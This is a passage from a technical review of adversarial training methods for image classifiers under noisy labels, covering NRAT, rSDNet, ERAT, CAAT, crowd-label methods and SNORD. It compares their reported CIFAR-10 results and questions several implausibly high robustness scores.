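Here $q$ is the given label written as a probability distribution. NCE comes from *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020). Dividing a loss by its sum over all labels makes the new sum equal to 1, so this can make any positive loss tolerant. RCE swaps the roles of prediction and label. Because $q_k$ is zero for every class except one, implementations replace $\log 0$ with a fixed negative number $-a$, which turns RCE into $a(1-p_y)$. This is MAE up to a constant factor, so *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) treats the two as equivalent.

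The reason for using both is underfitting. As *Active Negative Loss* (2024) explains, a normalised loss on its own does not fit the data well enough. The 2020 paper therefore combined an "active" loss, which explicitly raises only the probability of the given label, with a "passive" one, which also explicitly lowers the others. NCE is active and RCE passive. With equal weights for the two, the full objective is

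$$\ell_{\text{NRAT}} = \mathrm{NCE} + \mathrm{RCE} + \beta\max_{x'}\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)\Big]$$

The last term averages the two directions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Chen and colleagues reason that predictions on mislabelled images are less certain, which increases the difference between the two directions. The theoretical case for averaging them is weak because wrong labels do not enter the consistency term.

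In their experiments, Chen and colleagues also departed from the formula by generating the training attacks with ordinary cross-entropy on the given label, so a wrong label still affected the direction of the attack. When they used NRAT's own loss for the attack instead, accuracy under AutoAttack at 40% symmetric noise rose from 49.00% to 52.92%.

### Results against TRADES

Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD and β = 6. They also tested TRADES with only its label term replaced by NCE+RCE, which separates the effect of the tolerant loss from that of the symmetric divergence.

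| Noise | Objective | Natural accuracy, best / last | AutoAttack, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | TRADES | 81.37 / 74.76 | 54.67 / 37.99 |
| | TRADES with NCE+RCE | 84.52 / 83.89 | 54.89 / 49.35 |
| | NRAT | 83.88 / 82.72 | 55.38 / 48.70 |
| Symmetric 40% | TRADES | 75.80 / 60.23 | 45.68 / 24.47 |
| | TRADES with NCE+RCE | 79.40 / 77.91 | 47.02 / 44.09 |
| | NRAT | 79.00 / 75.87 | 49.00 / 47.15 |
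| Asymmetric 20% | TRADES | 82.46 / 77.71 | 50.68 / 48.10 |
| | TRADES with NCE+RCE | 85.15 / 84.52 | 51.74 / 45.76 |
| | NRAT | 84.08 / 83.36 | 53.08 / 48.55 |
| Asymmetric 40% | TRADES | 77.44 / 70.87 | 47.67 / 38.91 |
| | TRADES with NCE+RCE | 76.67 / 72.74 | 48.89 / 38.53 |
| | NRAT | 75.49 / 71.01 | 49.62 / 37.42 |

At the best checkpoint, NRAT beats TRADES under AutoAttack in all four conditions, but only by 0.7 to 3.3 points. Its lead is much larger at the last epoch under symmetric noise, at 10.7 points with 20% noise and 22.7 points with 40%. This larger lead matters because someone who has only noisy labels cannot easily tell which checkpoint is best. Most of it comes from the tolerant loss, since TRADES with NCE+RCE also avoids most of the decline late in training. The symmetric divergence adds at most two points of robust accuracy at the best checkpoint and lowers natural accuracy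 somewhat.

Under 40% asymmetric noise, NRAT loses its advantage at the last epoch and finishes 1.5 points below TRADES. The results for MART, which applies its label term to adversarial images, fit the theory even better. Replacing MART's cross-entropy with NCE+RCE raised its best AutoAttack score from 34.49% to 45.66% at 40% symmetric noise, but lowered it from 44.87% to 42.98% at 40% asymmetric noise. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their claim that tolerance may fail on adversarial examples under asymmetric noise.

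NRAT also handled symmetric noise better than asymmetric noise on MNIST, which has simpler images. Its AutoAttack score was 98.65% with correct labels, 98.61% with 40% symmetric noise, and 69.89% with 40% asymmetric noise. Chen and colleagues list no MNIST results for other objectives, so these figures do not show whether NRAT helped.

Another experiment used NRAT on a million generated CIFAR-10-style images with an unknown share of wrong labels. Compared with an existing method for such data, NRAT raised the best natural accuracy from 77.4% to 82.66% and left robust accuracy about the same, at 49.02% against 49.41%. Without knowing the noise rate, we cannot say how much of the gain came from tolerance to wrong labels.

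### Some of the scores are implausibly high

To reduce the remaining late decline, Chen and colleagues added adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Before each update, AWP slightly shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss, so training has to find weights that still work when disturbed a little. NRAT with AWP scored 57.80% under AutoAttack at 20% symmetric noise and 60.68% at 40%, and 62.24% and 58.39% at the same rates of asymmetric noise. The difference between best and last fell below five points.

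These numbers are hard to believe. The score rises when the share of wrong labels doubles from 20% to 40% under symmetric noise, and at 40% it is almost six points above the highest score in the paper for correct labels, 54.77% for TRADES. Other work deliberately injects wrong labels to reduce robust overfitting, so a small benefit from noise would not be absurd. But the results also exceed what other researchers achieve with correct labels. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, and Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, both report AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 with the same perturbation limit:

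| Training | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, correct labels | 47.40 | 46.74 | 47.7 |
| TRADES, correct labels | 54.77 | 47.62 | 49.0 |
| AWP, correct labels | not listed | 50.09 | 50.6 |
| NRAT with AWP, 40% symmetric noise | 60.68 | not tested | not tested |

These figures are all for ResNet-18, except the AWP figure from Wang and colleagues, which is for PreActResNet-18, a close variant. The best of the twelve methods they compare reached 51.65% on PreActResNet-18, and their best result with a much larger network was 52.10%. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives 46.95% for ten-step PGD training on PreActResNet-18. The PGD-AT score of Chen and colleagues agrees well with the others, so a mistake is unlikely to have inflated all of Chen and colleagues' results equally,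 and the problem seems to affect particular runs.

The clean-label TRADES result has two further oddities. Its AutoAttack score is 54.77% at both the best and the last checkpoint, although its accuracy under 20-step PGD falls from 59.95% to 55.57%. At the last checkpoint, the AutoAttack score is also higher than the 53.92% accuracy under CW-20, a 20-step attack with a different loss. This should almost never happen, because an image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if it withstands every attack in the ensemble. One of the two 54.77% figures may be a copying error.

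The difference between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack varies erratically for NRAT too, from 10.7 points with correct labels to 1.6 at 20% symmetric noise and 7.5 at 40%. In Yu and colleagues' results, it stays between 3.0 and 5.2 points for PGD-AT, TRADES, AWP and their own method. NRAT's lead of 3.3 points over TRADES at 40% symmetric noise is smaller than these changes, and Chen and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs.

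When Chen and colleagues used NCE+RCE in PGD-AT, natural accuracy was below 30% and robust accuracy was above 60%, which cannot be a valid measure of robustness. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so robust accuracy under an effective attack cannot exceed natural accuracy. Chen and colleagues left the run out of their tables and call its cause an open question. The network may have learned to predict the label from the perturbation. The attack uses the label to compute the perturbation, so a network trained only on attacked images could learn to classify an image as a cat because it had been pushed away from that class.

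The AutoAttack results would not be difficult to check, since the code is public. A check should include rerunning AutoAttack on the trained networks, counting an image as robust only if the network also classifies the unchanged image correctly, and repeating the training with several random seeds. Until then, the natural accuracies are the safest evidence for NRAT because they do not depend on any attack. At the last epoch with 40% symmetric noise, they are 75.87% for NRAT and 60.23% for TRADES, which supports the claim that a tolerant loss prevents much of the damage late in training. With 40% asymmetric noise, they are almost the same, at 71.01% for NRAT and 70.87% for TRADES.

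*Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (2023) supports this view with a different method, which also changes the training objective and leaves the labels alone. It reports better results than the other adversarial training methods it tested under both symmetric and asymmetric noise, with a lead of more than ten points in some asymmetric conditions on CIFAR-10.

### rSDNet: one loss for both problems?

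Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, hope to handle wrong labels and adversarial perturbations with a single loss. They take it from the S-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions with two adjustable parameters. Write γ for the first parameter, which they call β, and λ for the second. With λ = 0 the loss is, up to a constant,

$$\ell = \sum_k p_k^{1+\gamma} - \Big(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)p_y^{\gamma}$$

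As γ approaches zero, this becomes cross-entropy. A larger γ gives less influence to examples whose label the network considers improbable.

The sum over labels stays within fixed limits but is not constant, so the loss is not exactly tolerant. Jana and Ghosh use these limits to bound how much worse a network trained with uniform label noise can do on correct labels, measured by the loss itself. The bound grows in proportion to η/(K−1−Kη), which for ten classes is 0.08 at 40% noise and 0.8 at 80%. The bound does not cover asymmetric noise.

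Their guarantee for altered images is much weaker than the word "adversarial" suggests. It describes how the fitted parameters shift when a vanishingly small share of the data sits at one unusual point, whereas an adversary can move every image by up to ε in the worst direction.

The experiments train on adversarial examples, but not in the min-max sense. Jana and Ghosh attacked MNIST images once, using a small separate network, and then trained a new network on these fixed images without attacking it as it learned. With PGD images, plain cross-entropy reached 99.49% accuracy on attacked test images but only 65.16% on unchanged ones. The best rSDNet setting reached 99.58% on the attacked images. The networks evidently learned something from the perturbations that unchanged digits lack, which makes the similar explanation for the odd PGD-AT run more plausible. For the same reason, these scores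 are weak evidence of resistance to a fresh attack.

rSDNet does better on label noise alone. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise and a small network, it reached 52.69% accuracy with γ = 0.05 and λ = −0.8, while MAE did no better than guessing. The parameters must be chosen carefully, however, because with λ = −1 and the same γ, accuracy was 53.85% at 40% noise but only 36.88% at 10%.

### Symmetrised losses

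Lemire Paquin and colleagues offer a more direct way to obtain the constant sum. They prove that every loss splits, uniquely up to constants, into a part with a constant sum and a part that is the same for every label. Removing the second part leaves

$$L^{\text{sym}}(z,y) = L(z,y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(z,k)$$

where $z$ is the vector of scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities. The subtraction removes exactly the term that prevents cross-entropy from tolerating symmetric noise. For cross-entropy the result is the multi-class unhinged loss, $-z_y + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$. It protects against noise differently from MAE: it keeps pulling on examples that the network already classifies correctly, which are more likely to have correct labels. Because this loss can fall without limit, Lemire Paquin and colleagues normalise the scores. They also mix it with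 MAE in a loss called α-MAE.

The tests of these losses used standard training only, but two results bear on NRAT. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, cross-entropy reached 69.69% accuracy, NCE+RCE 86.03% and α-MAE 88.17%. With 40% asymmetric noise, cross-entropy reached 75.43%, NCE+RCE 77.75% and α-MAE 77.02%. The advantage of tolerant losses over cross-entropy thus shrinks from more than 16 points to about two even without adversarial examples, so the attack cannot be the only reason NRAT gains so little under asymmetric noise.

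The unhinged loss was also sensitive to the learning rate schedule. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, it scored 42.56% when the learning rate fell gradually throughout training and 64.84% when the rate stayed constant until a single cut near the end. Cross-entropy gained less than four points from the same change. Chen and colleagues varied the initial learning rate between noise rates to keep training from collapsing, so some of the differences between noise rates in their results may come from the learning rate.

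## Third view: keep the doubtful images but treat them differently

Relabelling an image with the model's own prediction can replace one wrong label with another. A more cautious response is to keep the image and reduce or remove the influence of its label. Adversarial training adds a reason to keep it, because the consistency term of TRADES needs no label, so the model can learn from any image. DivideMix is one such method for standard training. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) explains that DivideMix fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses to split the examples into a clean and a noisy group. DivideMix then treats the noisy group as unlabelled and uses the network's predictions as provisional targets.

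To find evidence against a label, ERAT uses the network's own predictions, CAAT uses a small set of trusted images, and A-LFC and MALC use the labels other people gave the same item. SNORD starts with hardly any labels, so it gives an idea of how many a robust network needs.

### ERAT: discard the label, keep the image

*Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) deals with training sets in which some labels are wrong and someone has also poisoned the images, altering them imperceptibly so that a network trained on them does badly on normal images. Its method, ERAT, uses adversarial training to counter the poison and semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled images, to handle the wrong labels.

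After a warm-up on all the labels, ERAT scores every example at the start of each epoch by the squared distance between the network's probabilities and the given label:

$$S(x,y) = (1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k^2$$

Unlike cross-entropy, this score depends on how the network divides its probability among the other classes. Suppose the given label has a probability of 0.1. If the other nine classes also have 0.1 each, the score is 0.90, but if one other class has 0.9, the score is 1.62. Cross-entropy is 2.30 in both cases. ERAT is thus more likely to treat a label as suspect when the network gives one other class a high probability. It treats examples that score no higher than the average as clean, so it needs no estimate of the noise rate.

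This selection can fail badly when the errors favour one class. Zhang, Huang and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10 with 60% instance-dependent noise, where the chance of an error depends on the image as well as its class. In their example, 27,634 of the 50,000 images are labelled "bird", although only 5,000 are birds. At least 22,634 of the 45,000 other images, just over half, therefore carry that label, so it is more common among them than the correct label. A network trained on such labels learns to predict "bird", and most of the examples with the lowest scores then come from that class.

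ERAT therefore gives each class a quota. With $S_k$ the average score of class $k$ among the examples selected in the previous epoch, the share of class $k$ in the new selection is

$$R_k = \frac{(1-S_k)^{\eta}}{\sum_{j}(1-S_j)^{\eta}}$$

Here η is a setting between 0 and 1, not the noise rate. At η = 0 all classes have equal quotas. Zhang, Huang and colleagues use η = 0.1, which keeps the quotas close to equal. For example, a class with an average score of 0.1 gets only 6% more places than a class with an average of 0.5. The lowest-scoring examples in each class fill its quota.

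They describe ERAT as needing no prior knowledge of the corruption. It doesn't need to know the noise rate, but its nearly equal quotas assume that the true classes are about the same size, which is exactly the case in CIFAR-10. In a collection that really was mostly birds, the same quotas would discard many correct labels.

The images outside the quotas lose their labels but stay in training. For each one, the network predicts class probabilities from a lightly altered copy, such as a flipped one. These probabilities become the target for a strongly altered copy and for adversarial versions of the image. The network recomputes the full set of probabilities each time, so a doubtful image never receives a single replacement class. The labelled images go through the same alterations but keep their given labels.

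Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested ERAT with seven kinds of poison and three kinds of label noise. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over the seven poisons, for the full method and for versions with one part removed or changed.

| Version | Instance-dependent, 60% | Symmetric, 60% | Asymmetric, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ERAT | 84.2 | 84.7 | 86.0 |
| Cross-entropy as the score | 72.5 | 77.6 | 76.7 |
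| No class quotas | 10.5 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| No selection of examples | 17.7 | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| No adversarial training | 37.9 | 40.6 | 43.5 |
| Plain cross-entropy training | 15.8 | 23.3 | 18.5 |

Without quotas, accuracy under instance-dependent noise falls to about 10%, no better than random guessing. Under the other two kinds of noise, the quotas add only three or four points. Selecting examples helps under all three. The strongest competing method on CIFAR-10, MSPL, averaged between 76% and 81%, although it uses advance knowledge of the type of corruption. On CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, MSPL slightly outperformed ERAT, with 54.2% against 53.0%.

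Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured all these accuracies on unaltered test images. They use "robustness" to mean that a network still learns well from corrupted training data. The AutoAttack column in their results refers to one of the poisons they applied to the training images, not to an attack at test time. The large drop in accuracy without adversarial training therefore shows that adversarial training counteracts poison. ERAT's selection might work just as well in a network that has to resist attacks at test time, but these experiments do not measure that.

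### CAAT: push the image towards its label

Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023), in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, leave the suspect label in place and reverse the perturbation. Where an ordinary attack raises the loss, an anti-adversarial perturbation lowers it as far as possible:

$$x_{\text{anti}} = x + \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

For a dog labelled "cat", this perturbation raises the probability the network assigns to "cat". If that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.80, the magnitude of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the "cat" logit, $1-p_y$, falls from 0.99 to 0.20. An ordinary adversarial example would lower the probability further and keep the gradient near its maximum. The network is also no longer trained to classify an unaltered picture of a dog as a cat, since the perturbed picture contains some evidence for the label.

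Zhou and colleagues point out that the relabelling method of Zhu and colleagues has a similar effect when there are only two classes. Once the label has changed from "cat" to "dog", an attack on the new label pushes the image towards "cat". But relabelling then trains the network to predict "dog", whereas CAAT still trains it to predict "cat" and makes that prediction easier.

CAAT does not make a hard decision about which images are mislabelled. Each image has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which add up to 1:

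$$a\,\big[L(f(x),y) + \lambda L(f(x),f(x_{\text{adv}}))\big] + b\,L(f(x_{\text{anti}}),y)$$

The part in square brackets is essentially TRADES. A small second network sets the weights from six measurements: the image's loss, margin, gradient size and prediction entropy, and the size and average loss of its class. To train this weighting network, CAAT makes a trial update of the classifier and measures its loss on images with trusted labels. It then adjusts the weighting network to reduce that loss before making the real update to the classifier. In the experiments, the trusted set contained 300 images per class, or 3,000 for CIFAR-10.

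The theoretical support comes from a much simpler problem, in which a linear classifier separates two classes with bell-shaped distributions and only one class has wrong labels. Zhou and colleagues prove that a larger anti-adversarial perturbation of the mislabelled examples lowers the natural and robust errors of the class with wrong labels but raises those of the other class. The method can therefore make the two classes' errors more equal, but the proof does not show that a deep network will benefit overall.

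The CAAT paper tested uniform noise and pair flipping on CIFAR-10, each at 20% and 40%, and reports that CAAT had the lowest natural and robust errors in every condition. The main text gives numbers only for 20% pair flipping, and the results for the other three conditions are in an online supplement. The paper also shows that, under 20% uniform noise, most mislabelled images received mainly anti-adversarial perturbations, which were larger on average than the perturbations of correctly labelled images. The share of correctly labelled images with ordinary adversarial perturbations grew during training. The weighting network therefore learned to distinguish the two groups, at least on average.

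The robust accuracies are harder to accept. The table converts the reported errors into accuracies, natural first and then under a ten-step attack.

| Training | Correct labels | 20% pair flipping |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.5 / 43.6 | 84.4 / 47.2 |
| TRADES | 80.4 / 50.7 | 83.6 / 62.6 |
| CAAT | 85.4 / 71.4 | 85.4 / 71.5 |

With a fifth of the labels wrong, TRADES has robust accuracy twelve points higher than with clean labels, and CAAT's is no lower. Zhou and colleagues took the clean-label results for PGD-AT and TRADES from an earlier paper, so a difference in set-up may explain some of the gain, although they say the settings are the same.

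A robust accuracy of 71% is also far above what similar networks reach with correct labels. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports 50.25% for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stricter attack, but that accounts for only a few points of the difference.

In the ablation, robust accuracy rose from 48.1% with ordinary perturbations of varying size to 70.7% when Zhou and colleagues added anti-adversarial ones, which suggests where the problem may lie. As in the odd PGD-AT run with NCE+RCE, the network may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation, which might let it withstand a ten-step attack without being robust. This is a conjecture, but running AutoAttack on the trained networks would test it. Until someone does, CAAT's 1.8-point gain in natural accuracy over TRADES with noisy labels is the safer result, though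 the comparison somewhat favours CAAT, which learned from 3,000 trusted labels that TRADES did not use.

### A-LFC and MALC: ask several annotators

If several people have labelled the same item, their disagreements show which labels are doubtful and who tends to make mistakes. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Learning from Crowds*, combine this information with adversarial training. Their method, A-LFC, gives each annotator $j$ a confusion matrix $\pi^{(j)}$, a personal version of the transition matrix. The entry $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives the label $l$ to an item of class $k$. The true class is unknown, so A-LFC keeps a probability $\rho_i(k)$ for each class that item $i$ might belong to:

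$$\rho_i(k) \propto \Big[\prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}\Big]\cdot\Big[\alpha\,p_k(x_i) + (1-\alpha)\,p_k(x_i')\Big]$$

The product runs over the annotators who labelled the item, and $y_{ij}$ is the label from annotator $j$. The last factor is the network's prediction, averaged over the original item and its adversarial version.

Suppose one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, calls a song rock, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, call it country. If these are the only two classes and the network assigns them equal probability, rock has a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and country has a weight of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the song is rock is therefore 80%, even though the majority voted for country.

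Training alternates between estimating the labels and attacking the network:

1. Start with the majority vote as the estimate of each true label.
2. Train the network on the original and adversarial items with the estimated labels.
3. Recompute each confusion matrix by counting how often the annotator chose each label, with every item counted in proportion to its estimated class probabilities.
4. Update the class probabilities with the formula above.
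5. Use PGD to generate new adversarial examples against the updated estimates, and return to step 2.

The estimated matrices were close to the true ones. On a set of film-review sentences, for example, one of the busiest annotators was right 49% of the time on one class and 48% on the other, about the same as guessing. A-LFC estimated these accuracies at 50.5% and 49.6%. Because they are so close to chance, this annotator's labels have almost no effect on the estimate.

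MALC adds a distinction between items that the network gets right and those it gets wrong. It appears in a two-page student abstract by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Misclassification-Aware Robust Learning from Multiple Human Labelers (Student Abstract)*. With $\hat{z}$ the estimated label and μ the probability that the network's answer differs from it, the loss is

$$L(f(x'),\hat{z}) + \lambda\,\mu\,L(f(x),f(x'))$$

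This approach follows the idea of MART, whose weights are misleading when the given label is wrong. Estimating the label from several annotators should reduce that problem, as long as the estimate is more accurate than a single label.

Both methods were tested on MGC, which is a music dataset. It contains 1,000 thirty-second songs in ten genres, each described by 124 numbers. For 700 of the songs, 44 online workers supplied 2,946 labels, about four per song, with a mean accuracy of 73%. In white-box tests, where the attacker knows the network's parameters, Wang, Ma and colleagues report these accuracies:

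| Method | FGSM (one step) | PGD | MIM (PGD with momentum) | CW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, standard training | 43.33 | 38.00 | 40.00 | 1.93 | 30.82 |
| A-LFC | 54.13 | 53.60 | 53.53 | 19.83 | 45.27 |
| MALC | 57.27 | 57.00 | 57.13 | 21.33 | 48.18 |

MALC beats A-LFC by 3.4 points under PGD. The 6.43% gain in the abstract is relative, and the average difference is 2.9 points. If the 300 songs without crowd labels are the test set, 3.4 points is about ten songs. The abstract doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. Under CW, an attack with a different objective, both methods' accuracy is well under half of what it is under PGD.

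Neither paper tests the obvious control, adversarial training on the majority vote. A-LFC's competitors all use standard training, so its lead may come from adversarial training alone. The comparison between MALC and A-LFC is fairer in this respect, but the results printed in the abstract cover only a small data set. A-LFC's network for these songs also had a single hidden layer, so it is uncertain whether the gain carries over to deep image classifiers.

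### SNORD: how few trusted labels are enough?

If a method discards suspect labels, it matters how many it can lose and still train well. Wu, Su and colleagues (2024) study the extreme case in *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*. Their method, SNORD, starts with a few correct labels and many unlabelled images. It trains one network with FixMatch, a standard semi-supervised method, to produce pseudo-labels for the unlabelled images, then adversarially trains a second network on all the images.

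The pseudo-labels contain errors, so SNORD avoids taking the most probable class as the truth. It draws a class at random from the first network's probabilities $p(x)$ and mixes the draw with those probabilities:

$$\hat{y} = \lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{drawn}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

If the first network gives an image 70% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", the target is 85% cat in seven draws out of ten and 65% dog in the other three. Over many draws the average target is still 70% cat, which preserves the first network's uncertainty. SNORD keeps training the first network and refreshes the pseudo-labels after every five epochs of that training. The second network uses the TRADES loss with these targets.

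On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues obtained the following results with ResNet-18. ADR is an adversarial training method that uses all the labels.

| Method | Share of labels used | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNORD | 0.1% | 71.71 | 47.12 |
| SNORD | 0.2% | 76.83 | 49.74 |
| SNORD | 1% | 80.60 | 49.47 |
| SNORD | 10% | 82.73 | 49.14 |
| ADR | 100% | 82.41 | 50.38 |

With 0.2% of the labels, or nine images per class, SNORD comes within one percentage point of ADR's accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding more labels improves natural accuracy but not robust accuracy. The experiment used more labels than the table shows, because Wu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its robust accuracy on a validation set of another 5,000 correctly labelled images, a tenth of the original training data.

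Most of the improvement comes from better pseudo-labels. With 1% of the labels, replacing a conventionally trained label generator with FixMatch raised the AutoAttack score from 31.68% to 48.72%. The mixed targets and the regular refreshing together added only 0.75 points. On CIFAR-100, which is harder to label automatically, Wu and colleagues found that robustness and accuracy dropped significantly once more than about 40% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. With 10% of the CIFAR-100 labels, SNORD reached 23.94%, compared with 26.87% for ADR.

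This suggests that someone with a noisy dataset could check a few images per class and throw away all the other labels. A method that keeps noisy labels should at least do better than this. In the NRAT experiments, TRADES with 40% symmetric noise reached 45.68% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint, four points lower than SNORD with 90 correct training labels. The two results come from different papers, but both use ResNet-18 and the same perturbation limit.

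Trusted labels would be harder to obtain with an automatic detector. SNORD's labelled images are a random sample, divided equally among the classes, and every label is correct. A detector tends to pass images that the network already classifies easily, along with some wrong labels. With only nine labels per class, one error would make 11% of a class's labels wrong.

*Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training without Guessing Labels* goes further by avoiding pseudo-labels, so errors in guessed labels cannot mislead the network. The method treats each unlabelled example as both positive and negative, and trains the network to rank positive examples above negative ones.

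### What the methods need and what they cost

| Method | Needed in advance | Main extra cost | Test of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERAT | Limits on the perturbations, classes of similar size | Several altered versions of every image | None at test time |
| CAAT | 300 trusted labels per class | Two ten-step attacks per image, a trial update and a weighting network | Ten-step attack |
| A-LFC and MALC | Several labels per item, with a record of who gave them | Additional annotation, repeated estimation of the labels | FGSM, PGD, MIM, CW |
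| SNORD | A few correct labels per class, plus a labelled validation set | A second network for the pseudo-labels | PGD and AutoAttack |

None of these methods requires a known noise rate. ERAT took about 17.8 hours on CIFAR-10, and would have taken 28.1 if it had applied every type of perturbation to every image instead of one chosen at random. SNORD took about 32 hours on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, including training both networks. These times are not directly comparable, because ERAT used the larger ResNet-34 and trained for fewer epochs.

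For an existing dataset, trusted labels are probably the easiest of these requirements to meet, since someone can check a few hundred images at any time. A-LFC and MALC need each annotator's answers. If the dataset's creators kept only one final label per image, someone has to pay annotators to label the images again.

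## Fourth view: an attack makes even correct labels partly wrong, so soften them all

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that a perturbation can make an image more ambiguous. The first three views assume instead that an attack leaves the correct label unchanged, so a picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog after a perturbation of 8/255. Adversarial training keeps all the probability on the original label, so by their argument it would create label noise even in a correctly labelled dataset. They propose softening every label, by moving some of its probability to other classes, instead of searching for wrong ones.

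### How a perturbation creates label noise

Dong and colleagues describe the truth about an image as a probability for each class, $P(Y|x)$, which we can think of as the shares in which careful annotators would choose the classes. The assigned labels have a distribution of their own, $P(\tilde Y|x)$. The distance between the two is the total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. Their lemma states that, with probability $1-\delta$, the share $p_e$ of wrong labels among $N$ examples satisfies

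$$p_e \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_x\big\|P(\tilde Y|x)-P(Y|x)\big\|_{TV} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The last term allows for chance. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is only 0.006.

Take 50,000 pictures of dogs in a dataset with two classes, cat and dog. Everyone recognises the unchanged pictures, so the true distribution is 100% dog and the labels match it. Suppose an attack makes each picture slightly catlike, and 20% of annotators would now choose "cat". The labels still give 100% to "dog", so the mismatch is

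$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|1-0.8| + |0-0.2|\big) = 0.2$$

and by the lemma at least 19.4% of the labels, about 9,700, are wrong.

However, nobody could identify those 9,700 labels individually. "Dog" is still the best single label for every picture, so relabelling with the most probable class would change nothing. Injected noise is almost the reverse, since it gives varying labels to images whose class is certain. An attack makes an image's class uncertain while its label still gives one class with full certainty, so a network that fits these labels becomes overconfident.

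To show that attacks cause such a mismatch, Dong and colleagues first consider an attack that uses the true class probabilities. For the attacked dataset they obtain

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_m}{2L}\,(1-q) \;-\; \frac{\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2}{4} \;-\; c$$

where $c$ is the lemma's small allowance for chance, $q$ is the average true probability of the given labels on the unchanged images, $L$ limits how fast the true probabilities change, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ limit their curvature. The bound is higher for ambiguous images and, while ε is small, for larger perturbations. If every unchanged image is perfectly clear, as in the dog example, $q$ is 1 and the theorem guarantees no noise at all. For attacks on a real network, the bound also loses something for every difference between the network's predictions and the truth.

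### Do people see the difference?

The argument therefore depends on whether such small perturbations change what an image shows. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) assumes they do not, and treats this as close to an inherent truth. It cites *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which says only that attacks *should* leave the label valid. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of CIFAR-10 images after AutoAttack.

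Bartoldson and colleagues' network was unusually robust, with 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, and they cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. Attacks on the smaller networks used in most label-noise experiments probably fool people less often, especially early in training. Still, an attack does make a correct label partly wrong for some images.

The evidence from Dong and colleagues is less direct. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then ran standard training on these fixed images. With ε = 16/255, test error rose late in training. It did not rise when they trained on the original images, or on images with Gaussian noise as large as 80/255. This fits the idea that the attack makes correct labels partly wrong, although 16/255 is twice the usual limit.

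### Two ways to soften the labels

Dong and colleagues train one network adversarially and use its predictions as labels for a second. The target for an adversarial image is

$$\lambda\,p(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\,y$$

The temperature $T$ divides the network's scores before they become probabilities, so a value above 1 makes the prediction less confident. If the adjusted prediction for one of the dogs is 70% dog and λ is 0.8, the target is 76% dog, and the mismatch falls from 0.20 to 0.04.

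The method sets $T$ and λ by minimising cross-entropy on adversarial versions of held-out images. The held-out labels cannot go into the mixture, because λ = 0 would then reproduce them perfectly. Dong and colleagues instead use the predictions of a network that has overfitted the training set. On CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, this gave $T$ = 1.47 and λ = 0.8.

Yu and colleagues do without the first network. Their self-guided label refinement uses the predictions of the network that is still training:

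$$\bar p_t = \alpha\,\bar p_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\big[\lambda\,p(x)+(1-\lambda)\,p(x')\big], \qquad \text{target} = r\,\bar p_t + (1-r)\,y$$

The moving average $\bar p_t$ still partly reflects earlier epochs. This helps because the network becomes more confident during training, including in its wrong predictions.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, at the best and the last checkpoint, for networks of the ResNet-18 type.

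| Method | Dataset and objective | One-hot labels, best / last | Softened labels, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic calibration (Dong and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 47.35 / 41.42 | 49.05 / 48.80 |
| | CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.50 / 45.53 | 48.75 / 48.39 |
| | CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 24.79 / 19.75 | 26.36 / 26.24 |
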